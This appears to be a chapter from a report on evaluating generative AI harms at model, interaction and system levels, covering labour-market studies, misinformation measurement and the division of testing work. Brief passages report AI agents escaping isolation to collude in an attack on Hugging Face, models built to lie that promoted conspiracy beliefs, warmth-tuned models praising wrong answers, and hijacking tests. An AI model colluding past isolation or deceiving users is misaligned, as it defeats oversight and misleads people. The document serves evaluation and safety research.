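Forecasts are available earliest but rest on the most assumptions. For one widely used forecast, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge which work tasks people could do in at least 50% less time with generative AI. They then rated each occupation's exposure by how many of its tasks qualified. High exposure may not mean fewer jobs. If accountants can prepare a tax return in half the time, their firm may employ fewer of them, or cut prices and take on more clients.

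Forecasters can also ask the people who will make the decisions. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, and to reduce their hiring of experienced workers by a smaller amount. The researchers had predicted that hiring of experienced workers would increase.

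In an experiment within the survey, some managers imagined needing extra staff for standardised tasks, and others for tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. This suggests that evaluators should look for early effects in routine entry-level work. But the managers reported what they thought they would do, not what they had done, and large firms were overrepresented in the sample.

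An impact assessment is more local. Before a hospital introduces an assistant that writes clinical notes, an evaluator could interview nurses, patients and clerks about what might go wrong and record current waiting times. Without that record, the hospital could not tell later whether the assistant had made waiting times longer.

Simulation lets evaluators study situations that would be too dangerous to create, such as thousands of assistants advising their users to sell the same shares on the same morning. The results depend on how the evaluator expects people to respond, and a simulation that can't reproduce a past market crash can't be relied on to predict future ones.

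Staged release can give the strongest evidence of cause and effect. A developer might launch a shopping assistant in 20 randomly chosen cities and hold it back in 20 others for six months, then compare prices and the sales of small shops. Starting with the richest cities instead would spoil the comparison, and so would people in the other cities finding a way to use the assistant. The comparison also ends when the launch is complete, so the developer has to plan the study before the launch.

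### Small effects across many people

Weidinger and colleagues point out that some harms are too small to detect among individual users but become noticeable across a society. The size of trial needed to detect an effect shows why. Suppose an evaluator compares two equal groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

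*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² ≈ 16/*d*²

people. The 2.8 reflects the significance level and the chance of detection, as in the calculation for the four-week ChatGPT trial. The 2 is there because random variation in both groups blurs the comparison.

| Effect (*d*) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

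Suppose an assistant raises everyone's score on a loneliness scale by 0.05 standard deviations, a change any one person would barely notice. If scores follow a bell curve and severe loneliness starts two standard deviations above the old average, the share of people who are severely lonely rises from about 2.28% to 2.56%. Among a billion users, that is about 2.8 million more people.

A bigger trial reduces random error but does not remove bias. If lonely people are slightly more likely to drop out of one group, the trial may show a difference of 0.01 that the assistant did not cause. In a small trial, random variation would hide such a bias, but with 160,000 people in each group it could look like a real effect.

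Nor would a bigger trial solve the problem of the job applications, where one person's gain is another's loss. The evaluator would have to give the assistant to some whole towns and withhold it from others, which takes many more people because residents of the same town have a lot in common. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of participants in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between towns. With 1,000 participants per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would then take about 70,000 people in some 70 towns for each group. Few evaluators could organise that, so most research on economic effects relies on records that employers, governments and websites already keep.

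### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records show why such studies are hard to interpret. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed data from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

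Total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were now about 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the researchers say that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

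The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Part of the gap also comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which might have grown for other reasons. Without that growth, the shortfall would be 11%.

Some of the evidence suggests that AI is a cause. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the task for the worker, but not consistently in those where it mostly helps the worker do it. The researchers distinguished the two kinds of occupation using records of how people use Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The gap also remained when they excluded technology firms or accounted for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022.

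Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to about 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the estimated change was −8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3, so there may have been no effect.

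Evaluators should adjust for education if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared and firms hired fewer of them for that reason. But generative AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after late 2022 and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

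The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. However, *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper that uses another set of government records, reports that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

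### Remote work as another explanation

Remote work spread shortly before generative AI and in many of the same occupations. Beginners may learn more slowly at home, and experienced staff may find them harder to supervise, so a firm with many remote workers has reasons to hire fewer beginners even if it uses no AI.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations by comparing hiring in each occupation before and after the two changes. It uses 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. It measures the share of new hires who were junior and the share of advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience.

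When the researchers looked at AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain the decline. In occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one, the junior share of new hires fell about 5 percentage points more by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the link with remote work stayed about the same, but the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

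The two exposures are hard to separate because they overlap. When the researchers ranked occupations on each, the correlation between the rankings was 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and cleaners are near the bottom. Researchers can distinguish the two effects only by studying occupations that rank high on one exposure and lower on the other. Therapists, for example, can often work remotely but have relatively low exposure to AI, while the reverse is true of bank tellers.

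The comparison could also favour remote work because the two causes are measured differently. The measure of remote work counts jobs that employers advertised as remote or hybrid, while the measure of AI is a prediction about tasks. The prediction is likely to be less accurate, and when two causes overlap, an analysis tends to attribute the effects of both to the one measured better. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulated data and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. They also found that firms and regions that had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors, but they had no comparable record of which firms had adopted AI.

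Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suggest the difference may come from the data. Payrolls record the people a firm pays, while CVs and advertisements depend on what workers and employers choose to post. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, by age in the payroll data and by the position's seniority in the CV data, so a 35-year-old starting a new career would count as junior only in the CV data.

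David Deming, a Harvard economist, questions AI's role in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He argues that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. This weakens the case that ChatGPT started the decline, but AI could still have made it worse later. *You're (not) Hired* reports an immediate fall in hiring after ChatGPT's release, which may be too early to be mainly an effect of AI because firms need time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

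### Why the studies can all be right

Fairlie and Wu (2026), as summarised by Rost and Stephany, found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This does not necessarily conflict with the payroll study, because the two measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. Someone who gives up looking for work and returns to university is not unemployed either.

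| Study | People or jobs covered | What it measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 at US firms that use ADP | Number employed in exposed and less exposed occupations | Jobs at new and small firms |
| Lambert and Schindler | New hires and job advertisements in four countries | Share of hiring that is junior | Losses that affect junior and senior hiring equally |
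| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US college graduates | Unemployment | Graduates in jobs below their qualifications, and young people without degrees |

All three results could therefore be correct. Firms may be hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, partly because of remote work, while most of those they don't hire find other work or leave the labour market. The evidence that young workers have fallen behind in exposed jobs is fairly strong, but AI could account for anywhere from very little to most of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

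Evidence from other countries is no clearer. Rost and Stephany describe a German study in which the association between AI exposure and young people's employment was negative but not significant once the researchers accounted for remote work and the recession. They also describe research in 110 economies in which job advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations, but not significantly more for junior positions than for senior ones.

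Records of which firms use AI would help researchers measure its effects on workers. A Danish study that Lambert and Schindler cite linked surveys of AI use to government employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But firms that adopt AI may already be growing faster or managing their staff differently, so comparing them with other firms can mislead. In the strongest design, researchers would give AI tools to randomly chosen firms, or departments of a large firm, before the others, and track hiring in both groups for several years.

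Governments may have to act before such studies finish. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in policies that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to harm. In this case, a government could pay for more training places for young workers, which would help whether AI or remote work had caused the decline. A tax on AI use would be harder to justify, because it would do little for young workers if remote work was the main cause.

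### When many people use the same model

Some system-level effects arise when many people use the same model. If millions ask it for ideas, each may get a good answer, but the answers may resemble one another. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2023), in which nearly 300 people wrote very short stories. Some wrote without help, while others could get either one idea or up to five from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were more similar to each other.

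An evaluator who graded each story separately would have seen only the improvement. To find the loss of variety, the evaluator has to collect answers from many people, measure how similar they are, and compare the result with work by people who had no AI. The experiment covered one short task, so it does not show whether literature or research is becoming less varied. Writers who spend months on a novel may change an AI idea until it is no longer recognisable.

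Sameness can do more serious damage when organisations use a model to make decisions. Suppose three employers screen job applicants, and each one's software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the three programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject the same qualified person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If all three employers use the same model and it judges the person the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Among 100,000 qualified applicants, the number shut out by every employer rises from 100 to 10,000.

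Each employer's own test would show a 10% error rate in both cases, so only someone who could compare decisions across employers would see the difference. Buying from different developers may help less than the calculation suggests, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Evaluators can check this by giving the same applications to several models and counting how often all the models wrongly reject the same person.

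### When assistants deal with one another

Assistants can also affect each other directly. Suppose a town has 1,500 restaurant tables on a Friday evening and 1,000 people who each want one. Each person's assistant reserves tables at three restaurants to give its user a choice, and plans to cancel two. The first 500 assistants take every table, and the other 500 find nothing, although there were enough tables for everyone. Evaluators who tested a single assistant would conclude that it had served its user well.

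Researchers study such problems by putting several AI agents into a shared simulation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates situations such as several agents fishing in the same lake. Each agent decides how much to catch and can discuss its plans with the others. The fish stock recovers if they leave enough fish and collapses otherwise. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best avoided collapse in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

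These models are now old, and newer ones may cooperate better. Evaluators still need to record the outcome for the group as well as for each agent. An agent that catches the most fish in the first month would get the best individual score, but it may also have done the most to empty the lake.

Groups can also develop tendencies that their members lack. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name for something. The whole population settled on one name without any central direction. Groups could favour particular names even when agents tested individually showed no preference. A small number of agents that stuck to a different name could also get the rest to adopt it.

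The names in the experiment had no practical importance, but the same process would matter more if assistants that negotiate with each other settled on a habit that put some customers at a disadvantage. Testing each assistant separately for bias might not reveal the habit, because it would develop only through repeated dealings. The result also suggests a security test, in which evaluators add hostile agents to a group and see how many it takes to change the others' behaviour.

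METR's August 2026 report describes an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents worked together. This is evidence that developers need to test agents in groups.

Testing groups of agents is difficult because they can interact in so many ways. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. Their behaviour may also depend on which models they use, whether they can communicate, and what their users have told them to do. Evaluators can start with small groups and add agents gradually to see whether new problems appear. They can also compare a group that uses one model with a group that uses several, since an assistant may cooperate well with copies of itself but poorly with a competitor's product.

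A large simulation also provides less evidence than its size suggests. If 1,000 agents trade in one simulated market, they influence each other, so the market counts as one trial when measuring how often markets collapse. An evaluator who runs 20 such markets without a collapse has tested 20,000 agents but obtained only 20 independent results. By the same calculation as for a single model with no failures, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 14%.

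## Putting the three levels together

Weidinger and colleagues, who used misinformation to illustrate the three levels, also include a case study of it in their 2023 paper. They suggest splitting the harm into narrower concepts before choosing what to measure. At the model level, for example, an evaluator can check both whether answers are factual and how credible they look.

Factuality alone is a poor guide to harm. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false, but few people would believe it. A real photograph can mislead people if someone presents it as evidence of a different event. In May 2023, several news outlets reported an explosion at the Pentagon because of an AI-generated image, and the US stock market briefly dropped. Testing the image generator could have shown that it produced realistic images of explosions, but not that news outlets would believe one was real.

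### One recent measurement at each level

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how assistants report news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), for example when the cited page did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of the answers, which is a better estimate of the error rate than 45%.

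Both rates depend heavily on which questions were asked. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The raters also worked for organisations that want assistants to credit their journalism properly, and the answers date from mid-2025.

At the interaction level, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 difficult questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. When these participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to distrust the assistant, and it persuaded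 them only 21% of the time in the fifth. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and an assistant with a perfect record was no more persuasive (38%). The assistant could argue for either answer in the fifth conversation, so the 48% measures participants' trust in an assistant that had been consistently wrong, not how often they believed false statements.

Wrong advice can also make people more confident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and offered them AI advice that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, when no money was at stake, participants who could consult the AI got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those who could not. Average confidence was 76 points among those who could consult the AI and 30 among those who could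 not.

At the system level, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied how the social network X corrects doubtful posts. Users can ask Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post is true. Volunteers can also write Community Notes, which X displays under misleading posts if other volunteers rate the notes as helpful. Of 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, only 968 (3.3%) had a displayed note. *Asking Grok* (2026) also reports little overlap between the posts that users question and those that receive notes.

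Many of the questioned posts were true, so the 3.3% understates how often X corrects false ones. Grok judged about 9,300 of the posts to be false. Even if all 968 displayed notes were on those posts, only about 10% of the posts would have had a visible correction. Grok can be wrong. Wack and Warren cite a test in which an older version agreed with a professional fact-checker on 58% of posts, although the fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 59%.

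### From wrong answers to false beliefs

Evaluators can't simply multiply these percentages together, because they come from different assistants, questions and people. If the measurements did match, the number of false beliefs left after correction would be

*F* = *N* × *e* × *b* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of answers, *e* is the share that are wrong, *b* is the share of wrong answers that people believe, and *c* is the share of those beliefs that someone later corrects. The table uses invented figures to compare an assistant before and after an update that halves its errors.

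| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 40,000 (4%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Wrong answers that people believe | 20,000 (50%) | 16,000 (80%) |
| False beliefs later corrected | 2,000 (10%) | 800 (5%) |
| False beliefs that remain | 18,000 | 15,200 |

A model-level test would show that errors had fallen by 50%, but the number of false beliefs fell by only 16%. If people had believed 95% of the wrong answers after the update, the number of false beliefs would not have fallen.

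Users could become more likely to believe an assistant's errors as it makes fewer of them. Jones and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start and became more sceptical only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. Users of a more accurate assistant see less of that evidence. The errors that remain may also be harder to notice, if developers fix the obvious ones first. Correction could become rarer if people check answers less often. These are reasons to measure all three rates, but they don't show that real changes would be as large as those in the table.

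Corrections can work when they reach people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models that researchers had allowed to lie made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. The researchers could make sure that their participants saw a correction, but on X, even a good correction doesn't help people who never see it.

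To get matching figures, evaluators could take wrong answers from a model test and show them to people who had asked similar questions. Some weeks later, they could check how many of the people who had believed those answers had since learned the truth. They could do this only with harmless errors, because it would be wrong to leave someone for weeks with a false belief about a medicine.

The formula also counts every false belief equally. A thousand people who are wrong about the dose of a medicine could suffer far more harm than ten thousand who are wrong about a celebrity's birthplace, so evaluators should run the calculation separately for different subjects.

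### How much extra checks catch

Testing at three levels should catch more harms than testing at one, but the gain depends on whether the tests miss the same things. Suppose an assistant can cause 1,000 different harms, and each of three checks catches half of them. These figures are also invented. If the checks are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 125 harms.

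Now suppose that 200 of the harms are invisible to all three checks. Each check still catches 500, but only from the 800 visible harms, so it catches 62.5% of those and misses 37.5%. The share that all three miss is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³ ≈ 0.24

or about 242 harms, nearly twice as many as before. Each check still catches half of all the harms, so anyone who looked at the checks separately would see no difference.

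| Number of checks | Missed if the checks are independent | Missed if a fifth of harms is invisible to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% |

More checks will never catch the 20% of harms that are invisible. Making half of those harms visible would help more than adding a fourth check. If each of the three checks still caught half of all harms, the share missed would fall to about 18%.

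Evaluators can't find the blind spot by comparing what the checks caught. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If evaluators applied this method to two of the checks, each check would catch 500 harms, and both would catch about 312 of the same ones. The estimated total would be 500 × 500 ÷ 312.5 = 800, which leaves out the 200 invisible harms. After finding 758 harms across the three checks, the evaluators would think they had found 95% of all harms, when they had found 76%.

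Checks can also miss fewer harms together than they would if they were independent. If one check catches exactly the harms that another misses, the two together miss nothing. This is a good reason to combine different levels instead of running three similar benchmarks. But extra checks also raise more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless behaviour, together they flag about 14% of it.

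### Where shared blind spots come from

Tests at different levels can miss the same problem because they use the same definition of the harm. If evaluators define misinformation as false claims that people believe, they will miss people who reject true claims. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the questioned posts and judged 51% of them to be true. Readers who doubted those posts may have needed confirmation that the posts were true. X's rules do not allow it to display notes that confirm a post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the questioned posts. Professional fact-checkers do not often publish confirmations either. Wack and Warren cite a count in which "true" or "mostly true" verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's.

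Evaluators can fix this at every level by including true claims that sound unlikely. They can measure how often the assistant wrongly denies these claims, whether people believe them less after a conversation, and how often public fact-checkers confirm them. Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluators to check what happens when a product labels fake content. Such labels can make unlabelled content seem more accurate, even when it is false.

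Testing at all three levels can also miss problems that depend on language. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government to questions in Chinese than to questions in English. Evaluators will miss this difference if they use only English when they write test questions, study participants and read social media posts.

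Evaluators at all three levels can also rely on the same source to decide what is true. If they take every false claim from one fact-checker's database, a false story that the fact-checker overlooked will be missing from the benchmark, the experiment and the study of how claims spread. Checking one model against another may not solve this problem. Wack and Warren found that Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This makes it less likely that the verdicts reflect a quirk of Grok, but the two models could have agreed on wrong verdicts if they had found the same misleading websites.

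Evaluators can look for blind spots by planting known errors and recording which checks catch them. The errors might include an invented quotation, a true claim that the assistant denies, and a real photograph with a false caption. If no check catches the caption, another check of the same kind probably won't either. Planting errors only covers those that someone has thought of, so evaluators also need open-ended methods, such as interviewing people and reading users' complaints. Evaluators with different viewpoints are more likely to notice different problems.

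### When the results disagree

Some results seem to conflict because the tests measured different things. EBU journalists found significant problems in 45% of answers, but NPR, a US public broadcaster, reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

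The 45% includes poor sourcing. On accuracy alone, 80% of the answers in EBU's test had no significant problem. This is close to NPR's three quarters, but the similarity means little because most of EBU's questions did not contain a false assumption and the two tests took place about a year apart. To find out whether assistants are improving, evaluators need to repeat the same test. For example, the BBC's own journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in their first round and 37% in their second.

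The tests also used different standards of comparison. The EBU compared the assistants with good journalism and concluded that they were not a reliable way to get news. NPR found that they were less likely than search engines to leave a false story unchallenged. Both conclusions can be right. Google objected that few people ask questions like NPR's. The rarity of such questions would affect estimates of how often users get false answers, but a government that spreads propaganda could still exploit the failures.

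Results from different levels can also disagree when both are correct. The table gives some common patterns and what evaluators can check next.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model does well, but its users do badly | Users leave out facts, misunderstand good answers or believe the few bad ones | Transcripts, and what users did with each answer |
| The model does badly, but its users do well | Users notice the errors, or the experiment made them unusually careful | Whether ordinary users get the same warnings and feedback |
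| Users change, but society does not | The effect fades, cancels out or is too small to show in public records | Results after several weeks, and the smallest effect the records could show |
| Society changes, but the other tests found nothing | Something else caused the change, or the tests left out the people affected | Places where few people use assistants, and complaints from groups the tests left out |

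The experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how the second pattern could mislead. An evaluator who told participants the correct answer after every conversation would find that a bad assistant persuaded few of them, but users who never learn the correct answer could trust the same assistant much more.

For the first pattern, evaluators need to know where users go wrong. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between whether users suspect an answer might be wrong, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. If an airline's chatbot gives a traveller the wrong refund deadline, the traveller might never doubt it, might doubt it but not check, or might check an outdated page. Each mistake has a different remedy, but most of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured the decision without directly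 measuring doubt or checking.

Without that information, a company could choose the wrong remedy. General warnings that an assistant can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects in those studies. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers included sources or visible inconsistencies. Explanations could make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. If the traveller does not have time to check, a link to the airline's refund rules is more useful than a warning.

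Evaluators should not average conflicting results. If a model answers 99% of medical questions correctly but an experiment shows that people with diabetes misread its advice on insulin, the high score does not make the advice safe. The company has to fix the advice and repeat the experiment.

### Using one level to correct another

A disagreement between levels can show evaluators how to improve a test. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that writes code. A benchmark may show that the code works, while monitoring after release shows that users often misunderstand it and use it in the wrong place. The evaluators can then add a test of how easy the code is to understand.

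Regulators have used this approach with medical devices. Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that some devices failed more often for some racial groups, and new guidelines then called for adequate representation in trials before release. The reports therefore changed who took part in later tests.

For misinformation, evaluators can use experiments with people to decide how much each error in a benchmark should count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people believe 80% of plausible errors and 10% of obvious ones.

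| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible errors | 10 | 20 |
| Obvious errors | 30 | 5 |
| Total errors | 40 | 25 |
| Expected false beliefs | 11 | 16.5 |

Model B makes fewer errors but would leave people with more false beliefs, so a benchmark that counted all errors equally would wrongly favour it.

Model-level results can correct experiments too. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model got wrong, so their experiments show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they receive it. The researchers also tried three newer models, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. To estimate how many people an assistant misleads, an evaluator would need to combine the experiment's results with the current model's error rate.

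Similarly, an experiment that gives every answer a sound citation could overstate how much citations protect users. EBU's journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. A more realistic experiment would include bad citations about as often as the assistant produces them, and record whether participants open the links and notice when a page does not support the claim.

Changing a test makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If an assistant scores 90% on the old benchmark and 75% on one with more plausible errors, evaluators can't tell from the 15-point drop whether the assistant has become worse. They can run both versions on the same model to see how much of a difference comes from the test.

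## Dividing the work among developers, deployers and third parties

No single organisation has the knowledge and data to test an assistant properly at all three levels. A company that trains a model may know little about the students who will use it, and a ministry of education cannot see the model's training data. Weidinger and colleagues therefore gave each party main responsibility for the level it can test best. The 2024 chapter on assistants kept this division almost unchanged.

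### Who is best placed to test what

Developers have the main responsibility for the model level because they know what they built and can change it. They can search the training data for private information, test a half-trained model, or halt a training run.

Deployers decide who the product is for and what it looks like. They can test it with typical users before launch and observe customers afterwards. If they adapt the model or add their own filters, they also have to test those changes, which the developer may never have seen.

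Third parties have specialist knowledge that AI companies often lack, in areas such as finance, public health and the environment. Governments can also use public data. Because they remain responsible for public safety long after a company has replaced its product, they are well suited to evaluation at the system level, where a study may take years.

| Party | Knowledge | Access | Incentives | Best-placed level |
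|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and changed the model | Training data, unfinished versions, the model's internals | Wants to fix faults, but also wants good scores and an early launch | Model |
| Deployer | Its users and the setting | The finished product and records of its use | Wants satisfied customers, but may avoid tests that could delay sales | Interaction |
| Government bodies | Public services, health, the economy | Official records and statistics | Have to protect the public, but follow political priorities | System |
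| Auditors, academics and civil-society groups | Specialist subjects and affected communities | Often only what any user can see | Have no product to protect, but need funding | Depends on their expertise |

These responsibilities overlap. Deployers hold private records of how people use their products, so Weidinger and colleagues think they are well placed to do some system-level work too. Weidinger and colleagues also want third parties to test models, because independent tests let outsiders compare products and give them more reason to trust the results.

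Dividing the work by expertise leaves a conflict of interest, because the company that knows most about a fault often has the most to lose by publishing it. When the developer and deployer are the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, that company has the main responsibility for two of the three levels, and only third parties can provide an outside check.

### A tutor built on another company's model

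In the 2024 chapter's school example, a cloud provider offers a question-answering model, and another company adapts it for students. The table lists suggested tests for each company and for third parties.

| Level | Provider | Tutoring company | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Errors by subject and language, harmful replies, resistance to attacks | The same safety tests on the adapted model, and errors on the school curriculum | Checks with questions that neither company has seen |
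| Interaction | A small study of how students ask for help | Whether students learn, notice errors or come to rely on the tutor | Studies of students whom the companies left out |
| System | Energy used per answer | Patterns of use across its customers' schools | Cheating, teachers' workload, gaps between richer and poorer schools |

To find out whether the tutor helps students learn, the company could randomly assign some classes to use it for homework and others to work as usual. All the students would then take an exam without the tutor, because otherwise their scores would partly reflect the tutor's answers instead of what they had learned.

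The company also needs the provider's results in enough detail to apply them to its own students. An assistant's average error rate depends on what people ask:

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

where each *w* is a subject's share of the questions and each *e* is the error rate in that subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model makes errors on 1% of general knowledge questions and 6% of mathematics questions. If 80% of the provider's test questions are general knowledge and 20% are mathematics, the provider will report an average of

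0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%

If the company's students ask mostly about mathematics, with the proportions reversed, the same model will get 5% of their questions wrong. The company can work this out from the results for each subject, but not from the 2% average.

The provider should therefore give the company:

- The version it tested, with its settings and filters.
- Results broken down by subject, language and users' age.
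- Known failures and a list of tests it did not run.
- Advance notice of any change to the model.

In return, the provider needs to know the students' ages, how the company has adapted the model, and what has gone wrong in use. The provider can then test the model on similar requests and warn other customers about the same faults.

Weidinger and colleagues want developers to run general tests as early as possible and disclose the results, so that companies can judge whether a model suits their purpose. Standard forms would help with disclosure. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes draft templates from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for documenting models and datasets. These templates are for public documents, so a provider would still need a private way to report an attack it has not yet fixed.

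Some risks go untested if each company assumes the other has checked them. Suppose a company builds a tutor on a provider's model and trains the model to sound more encouraging. Researchers who made models sound warmer found that the models made more errors, so the tutor might start praising wrong answers. Neither company would notice, because the provider has tested only the original model and the tutoring company checks only whether the tutor covers the curriculum.

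Age could cause a similar problem. If the provider studied only adults, its safety claim does not show how a 12-year-old will respond to the model. The companies could also fail to notice that a tutor is writing students' essays for them. The provider's graders may count each essay as a good answer, and the company's surveys may find that students like the service, but neither result shows whether the students have learned to write.

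Even if both companies test thoroughly before launch, the provider may update the model halfway through the school year. The company's results then describe a product students no longer use. An agreement to repeat certain tests before each update would reduce this risk, provided it states who will run them.

### How third parties work today

At the model level, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute work with developers to test leading models, including for risks that most academic groups could not safely study. The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) describes CAISI's tests of general ability and of whether models could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. For one security test, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and had language models generate thousands of realistic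 files. Evaluators can use such an environment to test whether an attacker can hijack an assistant as it works.

CAISI has agreements with leading developers that give it access to their models before and after release, and it shares results with them in confidence. That may help a developer fix a weakness quickly, but the tutoring company would not learn about the weakness unless the developer disclosed it.

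Third parties without special access can still test models if they know the subject well. The journalists in the EBU's study of news answers could judge whether a source supported a claim. In October 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at a security conference. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the exercise, in which two teams with varied backgrounds attacked AI tools for office work from four companies. The testers also assessed whether the list of risks they had received was useful, so the organisers could find problems with both the list and the tools.

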